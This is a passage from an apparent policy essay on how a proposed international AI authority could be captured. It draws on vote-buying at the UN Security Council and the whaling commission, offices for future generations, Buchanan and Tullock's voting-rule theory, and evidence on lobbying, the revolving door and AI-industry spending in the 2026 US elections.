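Olson also doubted that encompassing groups could keep serving the interests of everyone they represent. A union that represents every worker in a country should want efficient industries, but its members in one industry gain more from a special deal for that industry. They can lobby for it inside the union, whose leaders need their votes. The economist Assar Lindbeck told Olson that Sweden's main union federation had supported bailouts for shipbuilders, although these were bad for Swedish workers as a whole. Olson thought large political parties were more stable in winner-take-all systems, because a faction that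 leaves such a party can't win on its own.

A government on the authority's board would have the same weakness as Olson's union. It would represent a whole country, but a developer could persuade it to seek an exemption that made most of its citizens worse off, much as large banks won over their own regulators in Basel.

### What is a small country's vote worth?

Small countries have little stake in most AI decisions, so their governments might sell their votes cheaply. The best-known evidence of this comes from the UN Security Council, where ten of the 15 members serve two-year terms without a veto.

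Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid each developing country received while on the council with its aid at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by 59 percent while a country was on the council. For a country that received the sample's average of $26 million a year, that would be about $16 million extra.

The link between seats and aid could have explanations other than vote-buying. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country gaining influence generally might attract both a seat and more money. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations first by looking at timing. Aid rose in the year a country won its seat and fell back almost immediately after it left, which is hard to explain if donors had only just noticed its poverty. They then used the number of *New York Times* articles about the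 council to measure how important each year was. Members got essentially nothing extra in quiet years, but their American aid rose by nearly 170 percent in the most important ones. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis.

The 59 percent figure is only marginally statistically significant. UN aid rose by 8 percent on average, which could easily be chance, though the 53 percent rise in important years was significant. The UN result seems to come mostly from UNICEF, the children's agency, where Washington has long had great influence.

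Temporary members' votes have value even though one measure of voting power gives each temporary member less than 0.2 percent of the council's total and each permanent member 19.6 percent. A resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members can't pass one alone. Governments also want broad support because it makes a war or sanctions look more legitimate.

Kuziemko and Werker also didn't look at how countries voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) did, in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, using 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions. They found that temporary members received more money only when they supported American positions. Friendly countries got aid directly from the United States, while less friendly ones got loans from the IMF and the World Bank, where voters would find it harder to see Washington's part. Bangladesh, for instance, was drifting away from the United States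 when it served in 1978–79. Its American aid fell in 1979, but IMF commitments rose from zero to $85 million that year and $400 million the next.

The money may reward governments that would have voted the same way anyway. Carter and Stone (2010) point out that scholars have the same problem with campaign donations in Congress, which may go to legislators who already agree with the donor. *Democracy and Multilateralism* (Carter and Stone, 2014) reports that since 1985 American law has required the State Department to identify important votes in the General Assembly and has required aid to reflect them. The pattern at the Security Council shows fairly clearly that seats and loyal votes bring in money, but it can't show how many votes the money changed.

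### Whales and Caribbean islands

The International Whaling Commission allows a cleaner test because it deals with one subject, any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. From 1991 to 2006, Japan led the countries that wanted more whaling, while the United States, Britain and France opposed them. Many poor countries with no whaling industry joined Japan's side, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali.

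*Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel 2015) compared aid to each country before and after it joined the whaling side. Japanese aid rose by about $9 per inhabitant after one year and another $9 after two, and it stayed higher. For Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, the combined $18 increase would be roughly $1.3 million a year. Aid from the other three donors fell by a similar amount, but it had started to fall before the countries switched. Some governments may therefore have joined Japan because they were already losing Western money.

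The result for Japan depends heavily on five Caribbean islands, so it is not a sound basis for estimating the price of a large country's vote. An earlier study, *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolsak, 2007), also found that Japanese aid to 26 developing countries was linked to their votes, but Dippel reports that this finding disappears under standard statistical checks.

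The Japanese government has denied buying votes. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), a Japanese whaling official says that Japan gave anti-whaling India 187 times as much aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, a whaling country. But India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about 50 times as much per head. Small countries usually get more aid per person, so Dippel's comparison of each country with its own past is more useful than either side's totals.

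Dominica's fisheries minister resigned over his country's vote against a whale sanctuary and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. In 2010 undercover journalists filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating bribes for their votes, the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010) reports. The supposed buyer was a fictional Swiss billionaire who opposed whaling, so the films are evidence that some officials were willing to sell their votes but not that Japan had paid them.

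Whatever Japan's payments bought, they did not end the ban on commercial whaling. Ending it takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and the whaling side never came close. In 2006 that side won a symbolic declaration, which needed only a simple majority.

Japan left the commission in 2019, but the campaign continues. At the meeting that ended in October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, with support from Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The five sponsors may believe in whaling or may still want to please Japan.

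Buying votes on an AI authority's board would be more tempting if a simple majority could grant exemptions. Suppose a powerful government is ten votes short, and each vote costs $20 million in extra aid. It could spend $200 million of taxpayers' money to win an exemption worth $10 billion to one of its companies. The rival power could bid for the same votes, but that would raise their price without improving the decision.

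Secret ballots would make it harder to check that a government had voted as promised. Yet Japan itself asked the whaling commission for secret ballots every year from 2001 to 2006. Dippel suggests it did so because secrecy would also have hidden governments' votes from their own citizens. A poll for the conservation group WWF suggested that most pro-whaling governments had little public support on the issue.

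### People with nothing to trade

When a government sells its vote for aid, the payment goes to the government, and its poorest citizens may see none of it. They also have few ways to find out what they lost. Similarly, if an exempt AI model destroyed the livelihoods of a few million translators or small farmers, they might be spread over 50 countries, with too few in any one country to form a large voting bloc.

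These people can at least protest, but future people can't vote, pay or threaten anyone. In Tullock's contest, a group that spends nothing never wins, however much it stands to lose. Even a government that tried to count future people's losses might give them very little weight. If it valued each year's money at 5 percent less than the previous year's, as many cost-benefit studies roughly do, a loss of $1 trillion a century from now would count as only about $6 billion today, and the $10 billion exemption would seem worth granting.

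Future people would get some of the protection they need as a side effect of people today protecting themselves. An AI catastrophe in the next ten years would kill people who are alive now and can demand that the authority prevent it. Future people are more exposed when the harm arrives slowly or when today's groups would profit from making it permanent. For example, the authority might let a few companies keep control of the most powerful models for as long as the ban lasted, and everyone at the negotiations could be satisfied with that.

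### Offices that speak for the future

A few governments have tried to solve this problem by appointing somebody to speak for future people.

| Where | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 2001 | Demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | The Knesset appointed nobody after 2006 and abolished the post in 2010 |
| Hungary, from 2008 | Investigate complaints, obtain documents and intervene in court cases | A new constitution made the post a deputy's job in 2012 |
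| Wales, from 2016 | Advise and review public bodies, which must respond to recommendations | Continues under its second commissioner |
| United Nations, 2024 | None, since the declaration created no office | A review is due in the session that starts in 2028 |

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, chose a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, as its commissioner for future generations. He could delay a bill by asking for time to write an opinion, so legislators in a hurry had a reason to bargain with him even though he had no veto. Some legislators came to resent the office's interference and its cost. When Shoham's term ended, they could get rid of the office by not replacing him.

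Hungary's commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had stronger powers and used them mainly against pollution and harmful building projects. He lost his independent office when the governing party, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, adopted a new constitution that put Hungary's separate ombudsmen under a single chief. His successors became deputies who could investigate and advise but needed the chief for most formal action. The same government weakened many other checks on its power, so the change was probably not a reaction to Fülöp alone.

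The new constitution kept a duty to protect natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on this duty to strike down a law that would have let people drill shallow wells without a permit. Future generations therefore still had some protection after the commissioner had lost most of his power, because a court would enforce the written duty, but the illustrative authority has no such court.

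The Welsh commissioner can't block anything, but the law tells public bodies to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or prefer a different way of meeting their goals. The commissioner can also examine how public bodies behave, under the section of the law that gives Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) its name. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the first commissioner had opposed. It also cited the cost, so it is unclear how much her opposition mattered. Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, reports that the second commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers in October not to "take Wales backwards" with their new plans for the road.

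The three national cases show that present politicians decide whether future people keep their representative, and that future people can't punish them for removing it. The cases can't establish that such an office survives only if it is too weak to annoy anyone, particularly since one of the governments was rewriting its whole constitution.

The UN's Declaration on Future Generations avoids this problem by giving nobody any power. World leaders adopted it in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. It isn't legally binding. It calls for governments to take the long term into account and notes the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy, but doesn't create the post.

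### Who would capture the proxy?

A representative of future people would have more freedom than almost any other agent, because future people can't check the work, complain about it or choose somebody else. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks Wales for taking difficult decisions. Any organisation might use a device like this, but most also have real clients who might criticise their work.

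AI would make the problem harder because both sides can claim to speak for future people. A developer might argue that delaying a model would deny them cures and wealth, while safety campaigners might reply that the model could prevent them from ever existing. The Welsh office has already taken a side on one question, as the headline of Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* shows. Its position may be right, but future people can't be consulted, so another commissioner could have decided that they would want more computing power.

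The governments that appoint the proxy would be most likely to capture it. Welsh ministers appoint and fund their commissioner, and the Israeli case shows that legislators don't need to dismiss one. Developers would come next, since they could supply expert staff and pay for research on the benefits of AI. Campaign groups could also capture the office, especially if few other people applied to work there. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has studied enough of these offices to test it.

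A captured proxy for future generations could do more harm than no proxy. A developer that won the proxy's approval could tell the board that future generations supported an exemption. A narrow mandate would reduce this danger. If the proxy could object only to decisions that later generations couldn't reverse, outsiders could at least check whether it had objected to those decisions.

### Can the weak win through allies?

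Gunnar Trumbull, a scholar at Harvard Business School, thinks that Olson's theory greatly understates the power of weak groups. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he examines policy on retail, credit, medicines and farming in several countries and finds that diffuse interests often win. In his view, a group's main difficulty is persuading officials that its demands are legitimate, rather than organising. Consumers have an advantage in this because people suspect companies that lobby for their own profits, while a cause looks more like the public interest when its campaigners have little at stake.

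Trumbull argues that weak groups win by forming "legitimacy coalitions" with officials, activists and sometimes part of the industry. The members agree on a story about the public good, such as protecting people from harm or widening access to a product. By his account, companies had less influence over European farm policy and American drug regulation than most people assume.

The whaling ban fits this theory well. Whales can't organise, and neither can future people who might want whales in the oceans. Counting lobbyists would have predicted the wrong outcome, because campaigners and sympathetic governments won the ban in 1982 and it has survived four decades of opposition, including any spending by Japan to win votes.

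Applying Trumbull's argument to a world authority raises two difficulties. Trumbull studied democracies, where officials and politicians can gain by defending consumers, but the authority's director would need the approval of governments, some of which would not depend on voters. The coalitions he describes can also resemble Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, with an industry writing the details of the rules to suit itself.

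Future people, like whales, would depend on allies they didn't choose and couldn't hold to a promise. Defending whales was fairly easy, because few countries still hunted them by the 1980s and most governments gave up very little by supporting the whaling ban. But a government that blocked its own company's exemption from an AI ban might give up $10 billion.

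## Can founders write fair rules before they know who will gain?

A government that won't give up $10 billion today might have promised to do so years earlier, before it knew whose company would want the exemption. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In its sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they assume that people choosing lasting rules can't predict whether later decisions will help or hurt them. Such people have no faction to favour, so they should choose rules that would suit an average member over many decisions.

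Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan later called this condition the veil of uncertainty in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Their example is a dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies but might accept a rule against political interference with any price, because its effect on the farmer's wealth is much harder to predict. The uncertainty grows as a rule covers more cases and lasts longer.

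The philosopher John Rawls had already described a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment, while Brennan and Buchanan's is supposed to affect real people. Vermeule (2001) explains the difference with two people, A and B, in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*. Rawls's chooser knows that a rule will help A and hurt B, but not which of them she is. A real founder knows that she is A but can't tell whether the rule will help her or B.

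Rawls's choosers don't know which generation they belong to, so they have a selfish reason to protect all of them. Real founders know that they are alive now, so they lack that reason to protect future people. At the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason tried to overcome a similar problem by telling wealthy delegates that their descendants would soon be spread through the poorest classes. An American negotiator's grandchildren will probably still be American, so the same appeal would do less to protect citizens of other countries.

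### How large a majority should a decision need?

Buchanan and Tullock think founders should choose a voting rule by weighing two costs to each member. The first is the harm that other members' decisions do, which they call external costs. These are highest when any single member can act for the whole group. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street at public expense, the town would spend far too much on roads. The whaling convention's scientific permits had a similar flaw, since each government issued its own and the others had no vote. External costs fall as more members have to agree, and disappear at unanimity, when everyone has a veto. The second cost is the time and effort of reaching a decision, which rises as more members have to agree.

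Let k be the share of members who must agree. Suppose that external costs are 100(1 − k)² and decision costs are 25k². The total is lowest where a slightly larger majority would save exactly as much in external costs as it added in decision costs:

200(1 − k) = 50k

k = 0.8

The best rule is therefore an 80 percent majority. On a 35-member board like the IAEA's, that means 28 votes. If external costs were four times as large, the best majority would be about 94 percent, or 33 votes.

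| External costs | Best majority | Total cost at the best majority | Total cost at a simple majority | Total cost at unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25(1 − k)² | 50 percent | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100(1 − k)² | 80 percent | 20 | 31.3 | 25 |
| 400(1 − k)² | 94 percent | 23.5 | 106.3 | 25 |

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different voting rules for different decisions, and that a simple majority has no special status. An AI authority might require 33 votes for an exemption, which could do everyone else a lot of harm, but only 18 to change its application forms. When a training run is dangerous, the main risk is delay in stopping it. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered. That is a reason to let one official halt a run for a few weeks and require a board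 vote for anything longer.

### The trouble with unanimity

The formula 25k² understates the decision costs of unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock expected these costs to rise dramatically as the required majority approached unanimity. When a smaller majority is enough, the others can replace a member who demands too much. Under unanimity they can't, so each member can hold out for the entire gain, and the most stubborn do best. Even without bargaining, agreement would be unlikely in a large group. If 193 governments each had a 99 percent chance of accepting a good proposal, and decided independently, the chance of all accepting it would be only 14 percent.

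Unanimity also favours the existing rule, as it did in Basel, because anyone who would be hurt by a change can veto it. People hurt by the existing rule have no such power to end it. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that a member who minds being blocked as much as being outvoted should prefer a simple majority. A very large majority is therefore worth requiring only if acting is more dangerous than failing to act. That is plausible for granting exemptions from an AI ban, but not for tightening the ban's thresholds.

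Buchanan and Tullock assume that the founders agree unanimously. A treaty comes close to this, because it binds only the states that join it. But a state the authority can't do without could therefore refuse to sign until it gets favourable rules.

### When would a leading state want loose rules?

Suppose that, compared with strict rules, loose rules would gain a state 100 if it went on to lead in AI and cost it 20 if another state led. If its chance of leading is p, it expects loose rules to be worth

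100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

A state prefers loose rules even if its chance of winning, p, is only slightly more than one in six.

Uncertainty about which of two rivals will lead therefore isn't enough to produce fair rules. If the United States and China each had an even chance of leading, each would expect to gain 40 from loose rules. If the chances were 80 and 20 percent, even the weaker one would expect to gain 4. Both would want loose rules, and the authority would need their signatures most. The other 191 states would each lose 20, and the world would lose 3,740 overall.

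A larger loss from coming second would do more to make states prefer strict rules than greater uncertainty about which of them will lead. If that loss were 300 instead of 20, a state would prefer strict rules unless its chance of leading was above 75 percent. With even chances, both rivals would choose strict rules once the loss exceeded 100. A government that thought an AI catastrophe could kill its own citizens even if it won the race would have even less reason to want loose rules.

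Governments might also be cautious. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a community that picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison. The members would all have the same chance of getting this power, but they would almost certainly reject the arrangement because the worst outcome is so bad. A government that thought this way would treat a loss of 20 as if it were much larger.

Buchanan and Tullock admit that their theory has little relevance to a society if its members can predict its lasting coalitions and one of those coalitions has a clear advantage when the members choose the rules.

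### How certain are today's leaders?

The United States has led China in AI for years, but not by much. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. In November, the Hoover Institution's *America and China* put the lead at six to nine months and estimated that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity.

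Other evidence makes the lead look less secure. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. An expert quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile". The gap could also widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These findings are compatible because a small difference in test scores can still take months to close.

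Neither government can be sure of leading in ten years. But each could reasonably put its chance above one in six, while almost every other government knows its chance is close to zero.

Companies have more reason to be unsure of their future position. In Epoch AI's record of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Google DeepMind took the lead from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later, though the margins of error overlap. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If companies faced the same gains and losses as the states in the example, a company in a field of three equal rivals would want loose rules, while a company in a field of 12 would want strict ones. The veil might therefore work best on Chinese developers, but they wouldn't negotiate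 the treaty.

### Did real founders serve themselves?

In 1913 the historian Charles Beard argued that the framers of the US Constitution had looked after their own economic interests. Historians attacked this view in the 1950s, but McGuire and Ohsfeldt revived it in *Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (1984) with what they called its first rigorous statistical test. Their *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986) found that delegates who owned slaves, or who represented slaveowners, were more likely to vote against a strong national government.

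The convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to infer how each delegate voted, and for years they relied on the same 16 votes. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, re-inferred these votes from primary sources and tried leaving out delegates who had been absent. Delegates' personal interests still mattered, but their constituents' interests mattered less than earlier studies had claimed. Pope and Treier (2015), in *Voting for a founding*, used a much wider set of votes from the first two months. They also found that economic interests strongly influenced votes, although each interest affected only some subjects, such as representation or federalism.

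Sobel (2004), reviewing a 2003 book by McGuire, reports that personal interests affected specific clauses of the US Constitution more than its overall design. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory quite well. A slaveowner could easily see the value of the clause that stopped Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, but it was much harder to predict who would gain from having two houses of Congress. Sobel also concludes that the conditions for Rawls's veil cannot exist. That is surely right, but a veil of uncertainty can be partial. The founders of an AI authority might be fairly impartial about how to appoint its director but much less so about which chips to count.

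The founding of the United Nations is a closer but less encouraging precedent. The 1945 charter named five permanent members of the Security Council and gave each of them a veto, even over amendments to the charter. When smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft to show them that defeating the veto would mean having no charter.

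Selfish founders can also guess wrong about who will gain. Poland's Communists agreed to a freely elected Senate in 1989 and then won none of its 100 seats. They had good reason to be uncertain but didn't realise it. American and Chinese leaders could make the same mistake. If each were 80 percent sure of winning the AI race, at least one side would be overconfident.

### Would a delay help?

Making rules permanent should push founders toward fairness, because they can't predict who will gain in the long run, but Vermeule points out that this fails when founders care mostly about the near future. Suppose a state is certain to lead for two years, and loose rules would gain it 100 in each. After that it would be one of ten equal contenders and would lose an average of 8 a year under loose rules. These losses would take 25 years to cancel the early gain. If the state valued each year at 90 percent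 of the one before, they would never cancel it.

If strict rules didn't take effect for two years, the state would get its early gain whichever rules it chose. Only the later losses would affect its decision, so it would choose strict rules. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution applies the same idea by delaying any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so members who vote for a rise can't be sure of receiving it.

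For AI, the obvious drawback is two years without limits. Developers would also rush to finish large training runs before the deadline and could keep the models afterwards. In a similar rush, South Carolina reopened its slave trade in 1803 and imported around 40,000 people before the federal ban began in 1808.

A delay also gives the losers time to organise. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health insurance that was due to start in 2018. Employers and trade unions campaigned against it together, and Congress postponed it twice, then repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. AI developers would have the same opportunity to campaign against a delayed rule, and every new model would bring in more money for them to spend on doing so.

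The founders could instead start the ban immediately but allow no exemptions for the first five years. The people writing the exemption criteria would then find it hard to guess which company would benefit. However, the leading state would have to give up its early gain, so it would be less likely to sign.

### Rules that name nobody

General rules are supposed to keep founders from favouring particular people, but a rule can be worded generally and still single someone out. Vermeule gives the example of an imaginary law that punishes future theft only by "anyone named Vermeule". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a real and subtler case. It opened for signature in 1968 and defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country, but it covered exactly five, and no other country could ever qualify because the date had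 already passed.

One test Vermeule discusses is whether a rule creates a closed class, whose membership is fixed from the start. An AI treaty that gave special rights to companies that had already trained a model using more than 10^27 operations would fail this test. An exemption for companies with a good track record would, in practice, fail it too. But a rule that creates an open class can still be unfair, because there are so few frontier developers that a negotiator could probably guess who would benefit from almost any technical rule.

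Keeping founders ignorant also has a drawback, because they may need the same information that would let them favour somebody. Negotiators who knew nothing about existing models would set an impartial but possibly useless threshold.

### Should the rules expire?

Expiry dates make the veil thinner, because founders can predict who will be ahead in three years more easily than in 30. But Gersen, a legal scholar, argues that temporary laws let legislators use better information when they decide again. Expiry dates may also make it easier to agree in the first place. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

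Temporary rules can also become a source of income for the people who renew them. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that uncertainty about expiring American tax provisions let legislators extract rents from lobbyists. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, concludes that expiry dates harm the political process and lack the benefits other scholars claim for them.

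The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. That would be a problem for a treaty that expired every ten years unless renewed. If members thought a lapse would be catastrophic, they would renew the treaty almost automatically. Otherwise, whichever state was ahead by then could demand better terms, knowing which rules would suit it.

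It would be safer to let the exemptions expire but keep the ban and the voting rules permanent. If members did nothing, the ban would then become stricter instead of disappearing. On the board of 35, a leading state would need 33 votes to renew its company's exemption, though it could still threaten to leave the treaty if it didn't get them.

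## How often does capture succeed, and what has prevented it?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often capture succeeds, because outsiders can't identify it from a vote alone. If 33 board members vote to renew a developer's exemption, the developer may have captured them, or its model may be safe and useful. Researchers have only partial tests, mostly American, and their results are mixed.

### Why is capture so hard to prove?

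In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. He wrote that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads" and would lean further towards their view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

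Stigler thought researchers should work out the real purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that researchers who look for a winner will always find one, because every regulation makes somebody better off.

Hardly any case meets Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard, which also requires proof of what the industry did and intended. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board's exclusion of new airlines probably comes closest, but they have doubts about that case too. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, since a careful company leaves little evidence of its intentions.

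Some famous examples of capture look weaker when studied closely. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Every major group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people said the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service. Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour the industry had come from voters and elected legislators.

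Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, conclude that weak capture may affect most regulators but suspect that strong capture is quite rare. They express the difference as an inequality. If B is the benefit of a regulation, K its cost and C the damage that capture does, capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

where η is the smallest net benefit that would justify keeping the regulation. Suppose an AI authority prevents $100 billion of harm a year at a cost of $20 billion, and any net benefit is enough to justify it (η = 0). Capture would have to do more than $80 billion of damage before the world would be better off without the authority.

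Capture can do great damage without being common. An authority that favoured large developers in every dispute about fees might still do far more good than harm. Another might decide 299 licences honestly and still fail if the 300th allowed a developer to train a catastrophic model. Few of the agencies in Moss and Carpenter's book could do so much harm with one decision. Most of them are also American, with courts, a free press and an elected legislature to restrain them, so their record is a poor guide to how often a world authority would fail.

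### An innocent reason to favour large companies

Drug regulators can end up giving large, established companies an advantage. Stigler's theory would explain this as protection that the companies had obtained. Carpenter, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, suggests instead that a regulator is less uncertain about companies whose products it has already seen because it has more data on them.

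The same thing could easily happen with AI licences. Suppose a fifth of developers are careless, and a careless developer's model causes a serious accident half the time, while a careful developer's never does. A newcomer's model then has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. A developer that has already released three models safely is much less likely to be careless, so its next model has only about a 1.5 percent chance. An honest examiner who refused every application with a risk above 5 percent would approve the experienced developer and refuse the newcomer, even if their files were identical.

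A captured examiner might make the same two decisions as an honest one, but would respond differently to evidence that a developer is careless. In this example, a single accident proves carelessness and raises the risk from the developer's next model to 50 percent. An honest examiner would then start refusing the developer's applications, while a captured one would look for reasons to keep approving them. Rather than wait for an accident to detect capture, outsiders could check how examiners responded when an established developer failed a safety test.

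Carpenter reports that his model fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's theory does. Newcomers still suffer even when capture is not the cause, and an industry with fewer competitors may find it easier to capture its regulator later.

### Sunstein's objection

From 2009 to 2012, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In the same collection, he calls Stigler's claim that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation "false, even a kind of fairy tale". One of his counterexamples is a 2014 requirement for rearview cameras in new cars. Carmakers strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein says officials adopted it because they thought it was a good idea.

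Sunstein is partly judging his own work, and he chose seven examples from thousands of regulations. But his general point is hard to dispute. Carpenter agrees that Stigler's theory doesn't fit many regulations, and adds that the drug companies with the most to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought them "tooth and nail".

An industry that loses the fight over a new rule can still weaken it afterwards. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it is probably more common today than the use of regulation to keep out rivals. The distinction matters less for an AI ban, because an exemption would do both, weakening the rule for one developer while keeping it strict for everyone else.

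### What does lobbying money buy?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on nearly 60 percent of them. The side with more resources was hardly more likely to win.

This is good evidence against the idea that lobbyists can simply buy new policies. It is weaker evidence about existing policies, which may reflect lobbying from earlier decades. A new authority would have no existing rules to protect, so money might matter more in its first years than it does in Washington.

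Banks seem to have done better. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviews research on 47 financial regulation bills that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006. None of the bills that would have tightened regulation became law, compared with 16 percent of those that would have loosened it. Legislators were 3.7 percentage points more likely to switch to supporting deregulation when lobbying spending was one standard deviation higher, and 2.5 points more likely when the lobbyists had worked for them.

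These figures compare a legislator's positions on successive versions of the same proposal, which is better than comparing different legislators, who may have disagreed from the start. But the link is only a correlation. Lobbyists may have supplied useful information, or legislators may have been making reasonable compromises. Igan and Lambert also rely mainly on four studies they helped write. In addition, 84 percent of the bills that would have loosened regulation failed.

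Perhaps money matters most when the other side is poorly organised. Many of the issues in Baumgartner's sample had well-funded groups on both sides, while few people outside finance lobbied for stricter bank rules before 2008. An application for an exemption could resemble either situation, depending on whether a rival developer opposed it.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The best evidence of harm from the revolving door comes from the US patent office. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and to other companies they might have wanted to work for. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality. An AI examiner's job would be quite similar, because it would also involve judging technical applications from possible future employers.

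Other studies have found the opposite. Ed deHaan and three colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, who had worked on 284 lawsuits over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies in such cases had generally won tougher penalties, perhaps because this showed future employers their skill. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more people moved between banks and bank regulators when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring people for their expertise rather than to reward favours.

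Contacts are worth money too. When a US senator leaves office, lobbyists who used to work for that senator lose 24 percent of their revenue on average, according to a 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen. The lobbyists presumably keep their expertise, so the drop probably comes from losing the contact.

The effect of the revolving door therefore seems to depend on what employers want. A law firm wants somebody who wins cases, while a patent applicant may prefer a friendly examiner. AI developers would want both technical skill and goodwill. If the authority published the flaws each examiner had found, employers could judge skill more easily, and ambitious examiners would have more reason to be strict.

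### A test in the 2026 American elections

*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on election spending, reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September. The recipients disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The total includes millions that Anthropic gave on condition that the money not be used on elections.

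The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

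Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other politicians from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). If that happened, some bills would never be proposed, and election results could not measure that effect.

After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found a few days before the vote that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could hardly affect the result but might earn the candidates' gratitude.

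The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) counted the spending of AI and cryptocurrency groups together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* and found that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning.

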